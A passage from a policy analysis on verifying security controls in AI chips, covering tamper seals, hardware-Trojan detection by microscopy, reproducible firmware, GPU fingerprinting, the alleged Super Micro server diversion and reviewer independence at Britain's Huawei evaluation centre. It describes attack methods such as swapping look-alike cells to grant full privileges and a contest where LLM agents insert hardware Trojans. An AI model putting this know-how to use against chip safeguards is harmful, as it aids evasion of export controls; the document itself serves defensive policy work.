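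Johnston's team also proposed a better design, the "anti-evidence" seal. An ordinary seal has to store evidence that somebody opened it until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide or erase that evidence. An anti-evidence seal starts out holding secret information and erases it the moment anyone opens the container. The intruder then has no evidence to hide and can't put the information back. One of the team's prototypes used parts costing under $8.

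FlexHEG's tamper response works on the same principle. It wipes the chip's keys when somebody breaks in, and the chip's inability to prove its identity afterwards is evidence of the break-in. But a chip with an ordinary fault may look the same from a distance. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia data-centre GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, an honest owner of 100,000 chips would report about 450 failures a year, and a dishonest owner could hide many chips ruined in break-in attempts among them. Inspectors would have to collect the failed chips and open at least some of them to find out why they failed.

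## Is the chip that ships the chip that was reviewed?

Suppose reviewers have read a control's design files, tested its firmware and attacked a few dozen sample chips, and nobody has defeated it. BIS would still be relying on 100,000 other chips that the reviewers have never seen. Someone may have altered the design before it reached the factory, and Nvidia may have released new firmware since the review ended. A server may also not contain the chip named on its label.

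Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, lists what people have to trust when they rely on a commercial trusted execution environment:

- the design is secure;
- the factory built that design;
- nobody learned the chip's root secret during manufacture;
- an attacker who holds the chip can't extract that secret cheaply;
- the chip's computations don't leak data;
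- nobody can forge its attestations.

Reviewers can examine most of these using documents, samples and visits, but they can't tell from the design what the factory built. Nvidia has no factories and sends its layouts to contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. The only direct way to check what was built is to look inside the chips.

### Comparing a finished chip with its design

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, and no software update can remove it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well a microscope can find such changes.

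Most of a chip's logic consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation on a few bits. A layout file records which cell goes where. The experiment compared such files with real chips:

1. Thorben Moos had earlier designed four chips and had them manufactured in the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) generations. A smaller number means denser circuitry.
2. Nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip, so the red team altered the layout files instead, which made the honest chips look tampered with. It made ten changes per chip at random positions. In four places the chip now had logic where the file showed only filler, and in six it had a different cell from the one in the file.
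3. The blue team, which didn't know where the changes were, removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope.
4. Software aligned the pictures with the layout, compared each cell with others of the same type, and flagged any that looked wrong.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
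| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip.

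Puschner and colleagues did not publish a total cost. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told COMPAMED, a trade-fair website, that a better microscope would cost several million dollars. He thought the procedure was worthwhile only if someone already had a concrete suspicion. The procedure also destroys the chip, so a good result is direct evidence only about the destroyed chip.

### Much denser chips

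An H100 covers about 814 square millimetres of silicon. At the pace of the 28 nm test, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or roughly three and a half years, to photograph it, and the images would be too coarse for the H100's much finer circuitry. Better microscopes would be faster, and a laboratory could use several at once. False alarms would also be a problem, because the 28 nm test wrongly flagged about one cell in 4,100. At that rate, there would be some 245,000 false alarms for every billion cells.

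Keeping the control in a small, separate block would help here too. At the same pace, the laboratory could inspect one square millimetre in about a day and a half, though it would miss any changes to the rest of the chip.

In 2023 the researchers hoped that sharper images and better software would catch the changes they had missed. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), including three of the original researchers, tested that hope on the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They combined 50 examples of each type of cell to remove dust and noise, then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. Their similarity score is the share of electrical contacts that line up, so 1 means the two patterns match completely.

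Five pairs of cells in the 28 nm library had a similarity score of 1. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries each had one such pair, and the closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. The average score was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older generations and 0.5 at 28 nm. Less noisy pictures of the same kind would not solve the problem, because some cells look alike from that side. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in denser chips. That seems plausible, but they examined only one library per generation and nothing newer than 28 nm, which is several generations behind the H100.

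Their improved software missed none of the changes in the original test, but the 2023 red team had picked those changes at random. An attacker who knew the library would pick cells that look alike. To show what that could achieve, Dorschel and colleagues laid out a small open-source processor called Ibex and swapped two cells in the 28 nm version. They did not manufacture the altered processor, but in simulation it gave every program full privileges. A real attacker would need access to the layout files before production, which a single employee at the factory might have.

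The defence adds little overhead if the designers adopt it early enough. Dorschel and colleagues set the design software to avoid the nine cell types in the identical pairs, which made the 28 nm processor 0.013% larger and changed its timing by 0.047%. An attacker could still swap in one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. A reviewer could ask Nvidia whether the part of the chip that contains the control follows such a rule. Nvidia could probably answer from the cell library's design data without using a microscope.

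A fully malicious factory could still attack a chip without changing its layout, for example by altering the chemical doping that makes transistors work. Ordinary electron-microscope pictures of the chip would look normal. Dorschel and colleagues excluded such a factory from their threat model because they saw no practical defence against an attacker with unlimited control.

### Open designs for the root of trust

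Some companies publish the design of the most sensitive part of the chip. OpenTitan, which Google helped start, is an open design for a complete security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched in 2022, is an open root of trust that chip makers can build into larger processors. A Chinese or Malaysian buyer could read either design without asking Nvidia for access.

But an outsider who reads the design still can't easily compare it with a chip. The public files describe what the circuit does. Engineers convert that description into a layout for manufacturing, using the factory's cell library, which is usually confidential. An imaging laboratory would also need the layout to make the comparison. Ibex, the processor in the two-cell experiment, is also the main processor in OpenTitan. Reading its public source code would not have revealed the swap.

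With Caliptra, reviewers would also have to find out how the open block connects to the closed chip around it. If another part of the GPU could start the machine without going through the block, the quality of the open design would hardly matter.

Publishing a design also doesn't show who has copies of the keys. Bellemare proposes using a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny random differences between chips. The chip can regenerate the key each time it starts, so the factory doesn't have to choose one or burn it into fuses. Many small internet-connected devices already use such circuits, but Bellemare says their security limits need more study.

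### Firmware that anyone can rebuild

Firmware is easier to compare than silicon because two files either match or they don't. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ slightly, for example because the compiler records the time. Once the developers remove such differences, a reviewer can do the following:

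1. Read the source code.
2. Compile it and calculate the hash of the result.
3. Compare that hash with the one in the chip's attestation report.

A matching hash connects the code that the reviewer read to the code that the chip reports running. This connection is hard to make without reproducible builds, as the British centre that evaluates Huawei's equipment found when it tried to match source code to products. Nvidia wouldn't have to publish its firmware, because reviewers could compile it under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the hashes.

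The method still relies on a trustworthy compiler, since a compromised one would give everyone the same bad file. It also relies on trustworthy hardware, because the chip measures its own firmware. A hardware Trojan in the right place could report the expected hash whatever firmware the chip was running.

Updates are a more ordinary problem, because Nvidia publishes the reference values and can approve a new version by itself. BIS could keep its own list and accept only versions that independent reviewers had examined. But urgent security fixes would then have to wait for review, leaving chips running firmware with a known flaw. A FlexHEG device that required an update every three months would need at least four reviews a year. Reproducible builds would make the reviews easier, since reviewers who trusted the previous version could concentrate on what had changed. BIS might also accept an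 emergency fix for a few weeks while reviewers examined it.

### Looking at chips without destroying them

Someone who sends a chip to a laboratory has to trust everyone who handles it on the way there and back. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, proposes a way to inspect chips in place. Silicon becomes transparent at infrared wavelengths slightly longer than the eye can see. Huang removed the infrared filter from an ordinary digital camera, shone infrared light through the back of a chip already on its circuit board, and photographed the circuitry inside. A commercial machine that does something similar costs about a million dollars.

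Infrared images show details down to about a micrometre. That is enough to count memory blocks and other large components, but a logic gate in a 28 nm chip is only about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the images would not reveal two swapped gates. Huang suggests combining them with a self-test built into the chip. The self-test checks the fine detail, and the images rule out the extra circuitry that a Trojan would need to fake the test results. Denser chips would need a more elaborate self-test, because the same amount of extra circuitry takes up less space.

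Huang later designed a mostly open 22 nm chip to suit this kind of inspection, described in bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*. In bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), he estimates how much secret memory an attacker could add to it. An attacker could hide several kilobytes in an uninspected chip, but he thinks infrared imaging lowers the limit to a few dozen bytes, and only for someone with unusual access at the factory. That could still hold a copy of a cryptographic key, although the attacker would also need somewhere to put the circuitry that used it.

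Applying this to an H100 would be harder. An inspector would have to take off the heatsink and, because the design is closed, wouldn't know what the chip should look like. Reviewers could partly solve the second problem by taking an infrared picture of a sample before they destroy it under the electron microscope. Inspectors could then compare chips in data centres with that picture.

Infrared inspection conflicts with FlexHEG's enclosure, however, because the enclosure would block the camera and opening it would wipe the keys. Huang observes that designers of security chips for phones and computers already put tamper protection ahead of inspectability. Inspectors would have to photograph FlexHEG devices at the factory, just before the enclosure is sealed.

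X-rays may eventually be a better option. One X-ray technique can already map a chip's transistors without damaging it, but Huang notes that it needs an X-ray source the size of a building. According to *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, Puschner and colleagues also considered X-rays promising for the future and described the research as at an early stage.

### Choosing which chips to examine

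If a laboratory destroys the chips it examines, its findings apply to the chips that ship only if the sample is representative. A maker who knows which chips will be reviewed can send good ones. Reviewers should therefore choose chips at random from ordinary stock or buy them anonymously through a distributor. Arms-control specialists favour choosing inspection equipment at random for much the same reason.

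The number of chips the reviewers need to examine depends on what fraction of the chips carry the change. If that fraction is *p* and the laboratory examines *n* chips from a large stock, its chance of getting at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Someone who alters the layout before production changes every chip made from it, so *p* is 1 and a single chip is enough. Becker's suggestion of checking a few random chips from each batch makes sense against this kind of attack.

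Sampling works much less well if somebody alters or swaps individual chips after production. If 1% of chips are affected, the laboratory needs to sample about 300 for a 95% chance of getting one. At $30,000 each, that means destroying $9 million worth of chips. If only ten chips in a stock of 100,000 are affected, the laboratory would have to destroy about 26,000 for the same chance. These figures assume that the laboratory can recognise an altered chip, which the look-alike cells put in doubt.

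Chips that have already left the factory are another source of samples. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS ask owners at short notice to return particular chips. They intend this as a location check, since an owner who has secretly sold a chip will struggle to produce it, and they rate it as highly effective. A laboratory could also examine the returned chips, which would have spent months in a customer's hands.

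### Dummy servers with the right numbers

Substituting dummy servers for real ones, as alleged in the Super Micro case, is far simpler than inserting a hardware Trojan. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three men, including the company's co-founder, Wally Liaw. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) puts the value of the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that the men placed thousands of dummy servers in the warehouse where a Southeast Asian company was supposed to be keeping the real ones (Fortune, 2026).

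Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed contractor Willy Sun and another person moving labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies. The people meant to see the dummies included the manufacturer's compliance staff and the Commerce Department, which was due to carry out a check in December 2025, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October. Liaw denies the charges. Sun's plea makes the general account more credible, but it doesn't establish Liaw's guilt or every detail about the dummies.

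If the allegations are right, an inspector could have compared every sticker with the export records and found nothing wrong. A matching serial number doesn't prove that the sticker is still on its original hardware. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to look for signs that somebody has moved the stickers.

Asking the machines to attest would expose the dummies. But an inspector can identify a particular chip only if the export record lists its certificate as well as its printed serial number. The inspector also has to check that the reply comes from the machine in front of them and not from a genuine chip elsewhere. The timing of the reply can help establish this.

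Even a perfect attestation doesn't show that the silicon matches the reviewed design. A chip with a Trojan inserted at the factory would still have its genuine Nvidia key and could pass every check. Someone who extracted the key could also move it to another device, much as Sun allegedly moved the stickers, though with far more effort.

### Recognising a GPU by its physical quirks

No two GPUs leave the factory exactly alike. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying GPUs by the tiny physical differences between them, which an owner can't copy. In the test, a GPU's many processing units race to update a shared counter, and these differences affect the order in which the units reach it. The researchers record that order as the chip's fingerprint.

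The owner could record a fixed fingerprint once and replay it, so each test starts from a number called a seed, which changes how the race runs. Before selling the chip, somebody would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A server would later send the chip an unused seed from that record and compare the chip's answer with the recorded one.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs through a cloud service and ran the test ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the reference record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. The closest match was the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they used the better of two runs, accuracy rose to 100% (98.5% to 100%). In a separate trial with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

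These are good results for a first attempt, but picking the right GPU out of 24 is much easier than recognising one among 100,000. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they would need more fingerprints per chip at that scale. They also haven't shown that a fingerprint stays the same after the chip has travelled, aged or run at a different temperature, and if it drifts, honest owners will fail the check.

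Recording the fingerprints would also occupy each chip for about 12 hours before its sale, because a daily check over five years would use up some 1,800 seeds, each requiring eight runs of about 2.9 seconds. Whoever held the records would have to keep them secret, because an owner who obtained them could look up the answers.

The length of the test run is a bigger problem for location verification. If an owner could make the run 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide a move of 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel recognise that faster or inconsistent runs would weaken the location check. For now, the method looks more useful for helping an inspector on site check whether a GPU is the one that left the factory.

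GPU fingerprinting is also secure only if nobody can predict a GPU's fingerprint without having the GPU. Tee and Happel did not test this, and say that doing so would probably take several rounds of red-teaming, ideally with inside knowledge of how the GPUs work. There is reason for caution, because Bellemare reports that attackers have used machine learning against physically unclonable functions that answer a very large number of different challenges, as a fingerprint with changing seeds must.

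## Who is qualified to review, and what makes them independent?

Testing every part that a chip-level control depends on takes people from several professions. Between them they need to cover:

- protocol analysis, which means modelling the messages between chip and server mathematically, and needs little more than a computer;
- firmware and driver analysis, using the source code if the maker shares it and working backwards from the released files if not;
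- chip design review, which needs the maker's design files and software for simulating circuits;
- side-channel analysis, which means learning secrets from a chip's power use, timing or radio emissions, with probes and oscilloscopes;
- fault injection, which means disturbing a running chip, for instance with a voltage dip or a laser, to see whether it skips a security check;
- chip microscopy, which needs the chemistry to strip a chip and an electron microscope to photograph it;
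- attacks on enclosures and seals;
- audits of factories, key handling and staff, which mainly need a right of entry and somebody good at interviewing.

Protocol analysis costs little beyond salaries, while a good electron microscope costs several million dollars. Protocol analysis and microscopy also require very different training. Someone who proves theorems about message exchanges has probably never stripped a chip, and a microscopist may not be able to read firmware.

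Published research also tends to divide between software and hardware. Gu and colleagues did nearly all their work on the H100 in software. Where Nvidia's software was closed, they loaded modified libraries alongside it and inferred its behavior from the outside. The German-led team that photographed four chips under an electron microscope tested no firmware. The team behind DDRop, the attack on server memory, came from three universities and Google.

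Even a specialised centre can lack some of these skills. Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which examines the Chinese company's telecoms equipment, had nine years' experience and 39 staff at the end of 2019. By then Huawei had begun replacing American components because of US sanctions. HCSEC's first impression was that it would need more effort and skill in hardware analysis to be as confident in the new products as in the old ones, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

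A full review would probably need a team from several organisations, plus someone to examine how the parts fit together. A reviewer who specialised only in GPUs could easily have missed the TEE.fail attack, which went through the server's processor.

### The candidates

The table compares the groups that could supply these people. Their likely credibility abroad is a judgement, since nobody seems to have asked foreign governments whom they would believe. The table omits the accredited auditors whom Avellar and Grunewald would send to count chips, because counting chips takes different skills.

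| Reviewer | Examples | Strengths | Conflicts of interest | Credibility with a foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University hardware-security groups | ETH Zurich, KU Leuven, University of Toronto | Invent new attacks and publish them | May want grants or hardware from chip makers. Careers reward a striking attack more than thorough coverage | Fairly high, especially if the university is in a neutral country |
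| Commercial and accredited test laboratories | Cure53, EWA-Canada | Repeatable methods, and experience with confidential designs | The maker is often the client and may offer the next job | Moderate, and higher if the government's own certification scheme recognises the laboratory |
| National laboratories and intelligence agencies | Los Alamos, Argonne, the NSA, Britain's GCHQ | Expensive equipment and knowledge of how states attack | An intelligence agency may want to keep a flaw for its own use | High among close allies, very low with a rival |
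| Non-profit research institutes | Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, IAPS | Can take on long projects with no commercial return, though policy institutes such as IAPS rarely have laboratories | Donors may favour or oppose chip controls | Depends on the donors and the country |
| Hobbyists and independent engineers | Andrew Huang, the people who defeated Nvidia's mining limiter | Patience, cheap methods and few ties to anyone | May profit from a flaw by selling or using it | Low for a clean report |
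| Rival chip makers | Google, AMD, Huawei | Know how to design such a chip and where designers cut corners | Gain from a competitor's embarrassment and could learn its secrets | Beijing might believe Huawei about Nvidia's chips, but Washington would not |

No group is good at every kind of review. University researchers are the most likely to find something new, but they have little reason to spend six months confirming that 200 dull parts of a design work properly. An accredited laboratory will do that if paid, although how well certified products have resisted attack is a separate question.

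A university or public institute in a third country may have the best chance of reassuring both the US and Chinese governments. It would still have to get the design files from Nvidia, which would complicate its independence.

### Five tests of independence

HCSEC is an awkward case for the working definition of an independent reviewer as somebody the maker neither employs nor controls. Huawei owns the centre, pays for it and employs everyone who works there, yet the centre's findings about Huawei have been harsher than almost anything an outside laboratory has published about a client. "Independent" seems to bundle together several questions that can have different answers:

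- Who pays for the review?
- Who chooses the reviewers?
- Who decides what they examine?
- Who can publish the results, or stop publication?
- Who needs the maker afterwards, for work, chips or data?

The table applies them to three real arrangements. The details for HCSEC are for 2020 and come mostly from the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

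| | Blaze on the Clipper chip, 1994 | Gu and colleagues on the H100, 2026 | HCSEC on Huawei's equipment, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | AT&T, his employer, which sold phones containing the chip | Their employers, IBM and Ohio State University | Huawei |
| Who chooses the reviewers | The NSA chose to give him sample cards | They chose themselves | GCHQ leads senior appointments, and NCSC sponsors everyone's security clearance |
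| Who sets the scope | Blaze | The researchers, as far as closed firmware allowed | NCSC, HCSEC and the telecoms companies, with NCSC signing off |
| Who may publish | Blaze, with the NSA's agreement and his managers' support | The researchers, who also told Nvidia privately | A board with a government chair and a Huawei deputy chair |
| Who needs the maker | He needed the NSA's cards and his job at AT&T | They need Nvidia's GPUs and drivers, and IBM rents out Nvidia GPUs in its cloud | The staff are Huawei employees and need its code and equipment |

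Blaze would fail a test of independence based only on who paid him, because AT&T had a commercial interest in the chip he was attacking. Being able to publish protected his work. If the AT&T executives who disliked the paper had been able to block it, his freedom to choose his own methods would have mattered little.

Gu and colleagues had considerable freedom over scope and publication, since nobody at Nvidia could tell them what to study, but they had the least access. Reviewers throughout this field face the same trade-off between independence and access, because only the maker can supply internal documents, source code and special test samples, and it will probably want something in return, even if that is only a say over the scope.

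University groups can also depend on a maker in less visible ways. Nvidia's grant programme gives academics GPUs and computing time. If a laboratory uses such a grant for medical imaging and a doctoral student in the same department wants to attack the H100's attestation, the professor may hesitate even if the grant terms don't mention security research, particularly if the group plans to apply again next year. This influence is hard to detect because the project never starts. This doesn't mean that researchers who take grants write dishonest papers.

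Researchers can cut some of these ties fairly cheaply. They can buy chips through a distributor with public money, or rent them, as Tee and Happel did for their fingerprinting experiment. Renting rules out most physical attacks, though, because a cloud company won't let its customers open the servers. And researchers can get the design files only from the maker.

A reviewer can also depend on somebody other than the maker. A laboratory that gets most of its income from BIS contracts may be reluctant to report that BIS's favoured control doesn't work. The same goes for an institute whose donors campaigned for the Chip Security Act. The five questions are therefore worth asking about anyone who wants the control to succeed, as well as about Nvidia.

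### The Huawei centre

In the mid-2000s BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, chose Huawei to supply equipment for a major network upgrade. Officials did not tell ministers about the deal until 2006. British intelligence later warned that a hostile state might exploit flaws in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic, according to *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure*, a 2013 parliamentary report by the Intelligence and Security Committee. As more telecoms companies bought from Huawei, the government persuaded it to set up HCSEC, where people with British security clearance would look for flaws. The centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

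The centre started slowly. Huawei did not begin releasing the code it needed until March 2012, 16 months after the centre opened. Using the centre was also voluntary, and only three of the five British telecoms companies with Huawei equipment did so.

#### The argument over who should employ the staff

The Intelligence and Security Committee had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre and GCHQ ran it. When members learned that Huawei did both, they called it a "self-policing arrangement" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff.

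GCHQ defended keeping the centre's staff as Huawei employees. The director, a former GCHQ deputy director, controlled the centre's hiring and budget, and no manager in China had any say over his technical staff's pay or promotion. As employees, the staff could look up flaws in Huawei's internal defect database, which the company almost never opened to outsiders. GCHQ also thought employees had more influence over Huawei's engineers than independent contractors such as EWA-Canada did, and said the contractors had too little.

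The committee was not convinced. It accepted that employees might get Huawei to write better software, but said this would not protect Britain against flaws inserted on purpose. It also pointed out that GCHQ was comparing Huawei's employees with outside contractors, when the committee had proposed using GCHQ's own staff.

The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the national security adviser, mostly supported GCHQ's position. It found that Huawei's employment of the centre's staff appeared to create conflicts of interest but was the best way to guarantee access to products, code and engineers. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone outside the company. The government might also become liable for commercial losses if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers. In addition,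 Britain had too few people with the right skills to fill the posts at HCSEC, GCHQ and the relevant ministries.

The adviser kept the staff at Huawei but changed who supervised them. GCHQ would lead the selection of senior staff, and a new Oversight Board would report every year on the centre's competence and independence. A GCHQ official chairs the board, a Huawei executive is deputy chair, and the other members come from Huawei, government departments and telecoms companies. The board normally works by consensus, but GCHQ has the final say.

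Each year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young also audits whether the centre operates independently of Huawei's headquarters, at the government's expense. The auditors look at budgets, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting. They do not assess the quality of the technical work or whether the overall arrangement is a good one. They would probably notice if headquarters withheld money, but would have much more trouble noticing if an analyst softened a finding to please his employer.

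#### What the centre found

The HCSEC Oversight Board accepted in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Three years later, it gave "only limited assurance" of this in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*.

Its reasons are clearest in the 2019 report. One was that HCSEC could not show that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks. HCSEC tried to rebuild four products from source and compare the results with Huawei's released versions. It found build machines cluttered with leftovers from earlier work, and compilers that could produce different output from the same input. One product, a piece of broadband equipment, did get a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version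 because it was incompatible with the rest of their networks. HCSEC had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings. By 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board thought HCSEC had clearly been right.

The other reason was the quality of the code. In 2018 HCSEC completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. It also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the newer of which was supposed to show the benefit of Huawei's improvements. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, along with 304 partial copies. Huawei had cut the full copies to six in the newer version, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

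HCSEC also checked the code on one of the base station's public-facing circuit boards for three families of memory-handling functions. In each family, between 9% and 22% of the direct calls went to unsafe versions. In some places, the code gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one. HCSEC's oversight board thought that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice".

Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) called the board's findings "vital input" for a programme to improve its software, which had an initial budget of $2 billion. The board replied, in effect, that setting a budget did not amount to having a plan.

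"Limited assurance" meant that NCSC understood the defects in the existing equipment well enough to direct emergency repairs if it had to, but had no such knowledge of future products. NCSC had not seen a credible plan for fixing the way Huawei wrote software, and it thought new products would very probably have new problems.

NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but that judgement covered only the flaws HCSEC had found. HCSEC couldn't match the source code to the product, so it couldn't rule out a deliberate back door. GCHQ had also told Parliament years earlier that nobody could search a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything. After eight years and much useful work, HCSEC still hadn't settled the suspicion that led the government to ask for the centre.

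#### How independent it was

The best evidence of HCSEC's independence comes from 2019. Its staff, who are Huawei employees, normally report a flaw to NCSC, the affected telecoms companies and Huawei at the same time. That year they found a flaw of national significance and, on the government's behalf, withheld the full details from Huawei until British companies had been given time to protect themselves. The board's unanimous agreement on its critical reports is further evidence, since its members included Huawei executives.

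Huawei's progress was uneven. By the end of 2019, HCSEC had matched eight product builds to their source code. Huawei had also fixed a set of critical flaws in its broadband equipment, but the fix introduced another major problem, and NCSC made Huawei rewrite the code. In 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability HCSEC reported, but the board still saw "no overall improvement" in product quality.

Huawei's remaining influence came through supply and contracts. In 2020 it missed the agreed deadline for six of the nine pieces of hardware that HCSEC requested, and the auditors had reported similar delays in earlier years. A contractual matter also limited NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board was satisfied that the late deliveries had done no harm, but it insisted that nothing should constrain NCSC's choice. For a similar centre for AI chips, the maker's control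 over what reaches the laboratory, and when, is probably a greater concern than the maker editing reports.

In July 2020, after the United States tightened its sanctions, the UK government told telecoms companies to stop buying certain Huawei products but allowed existing Huawei products to stay in use until 2027. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) feared that it and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) could no longer provide enough assurance once Huawei had to change its components. The sanctions had also made it harder for HCSEC to buy testing tools, so Huawei moved HCSEC into a separate subsidiary.

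The public reports then stopped. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the *Telegraph*, attributes the decision to Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary. If that is right, the government that was supposed to guarantee the centre's candour stopped its reports from being published. Britain has since moved further towards keeping suppliers out, and ministers may soon get new powers to restrict risky ones (Townsend, 2026, *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*).

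BIS could copy much of this. Nvidia would pay for a centre staffed by Americans with security clearance, BIS would help choose its director and set its programme, and a board would publish the results. That might well satisfy the US government about evasion, as long as the centre had the laboratory skills that HCSEC lacked.

It would not reassure a foreign buyer worried about back doors. The closer equivalent for China would be a centre in China, with Chinese staff who answered to the Chinese government. HCSEC's rules would then let Beijing learn of flaws in Nvidia's chips as soon as Nvidia did, and occasionally sooner, while American agencies were using the same chips. Washington seems very unlikely to agree to that. Malaysia or the Gulf states might be easier cases, though they would raise a milder form of the same problem.

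### AI systems as reviewers

HCSEC was always short of people to read code. In 2019 Britain's four operators were running five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Its analysts needed tools that scanned all of the software to cover such large products. NCSC thought the centre found so many more flaws that year partly because it was becoming more effective.

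AI agents take this a good deal further, because they can read the code, form a theory about a weakness, write a test and try again without an analyst directing each step. Researchers are now applying them to chip designs as well. In May 2026 a hardware-security group at Texas A&M University launched a contest for agents that attack a chip's design before anyone manufactures it, described in the SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026). The agents had three kinds of task:

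- finding security flaws in a design;
- inserting working hardware Trojans;
- defeating obfuscation, which is the deliberate scrambling of a circuit's description so that nobody can easily understand or copy it.

The targets ranged from the designers' high-level code to the list of logic gates that engineers produce from it. The organisers set the finals for 26 July at a chip-design conference in California, about nine weeks after the launch. They planned to score entries on criteria including how reliably the attacks worked, how little human help the agent needed and how well it handled different designs. Finalists also had to show the agent's reasoning and tool use live.

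The announcement shows that specialists think an agent might do the whole process alone, from reading a design to attacking it, though it isn't evidence of how well the agents performed. If the specialists are right, groups with time and access but few staff will gain most. A university group of five could check every firmware release instead of one a year. A small laboratory in Malaysia could examine a published root of trust such as Caliptra without first hiring a team of chip designers.

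The same tools also help attackers. An agent that can insert a Trojan into a gate list would be useful to a dishonest employee at a chip factory. An agent that can undo obfuscation would give chipmakers another reason not to hand over their files.

Agents can read source code faster, but that wouldn't have solved HCSEC's central problem, because reviewing code that doesn't match the maker's product can't establish whether the product is secure. Agents also can't fix late hardware deliveries.

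Much of the work listed at the start of this section still requires a laboratory. Somebody has to strip the chip, run the microscope, attach probes, aim the laser and open the enclosure. Software can help interpret the results, but it can't tell apart two cells that look identical under the microscope. Interviewing staff and auditing how a factory handles its keys also require a visit.

The tests of independence also apply to the AI model the reviewers use. The companies that make the leading models buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips, and Google also designs competing chips. Nvidia would have good reason to refuse to upload its design files to a competitor's servers. Reviewers could avoid the upload by running a model with downloadable weights on a machine inside Nvidia's building, but they would have to bring the model themselves and check that nobody had altered it.

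As with human reviewers, who built an AI model matters mainly when the model finds no flaws. A regulator then needs to know what the model examined and what it tried. A complete log, like the display the contest required, would let a second team look for gaps. That team should preferably use a different company's model, because two copies of the same model would tend to miss the same flaws.

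## What access, legal protection and disclosure rules do reviewers need?

How much reviewers can conclude about a chip depends largely on the access its maker gives them, and each further kind of access lets them answer more questions. If they have only a chip bought from a distributor, they may be able to show that an attack works, but they have no good way to show that the chip lacks a hidden command.

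| What the reviewers have | What they can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A bought or rented chip and public documents | That a particular attack works | Whether other attacks exist |
| Internal design documents | Whether the design, as written, would do what the maker claims | Whether the engineers followed it |
| Firmware source code | Bugs and undeclared functions in that code | Whether the chips on sale run it, and what the hardware underneath does |
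| Debug units, test machines or samples with known keys | Whether a suspected flaw is real, and how hard it is to exploit | Whether an ordinary chip behaves the same way |
| Hardware design files and microcode (a processor's lowest-level instructions) | Whether any route leads from an outside message to a function that stops the chip | Whether the factory built that design |
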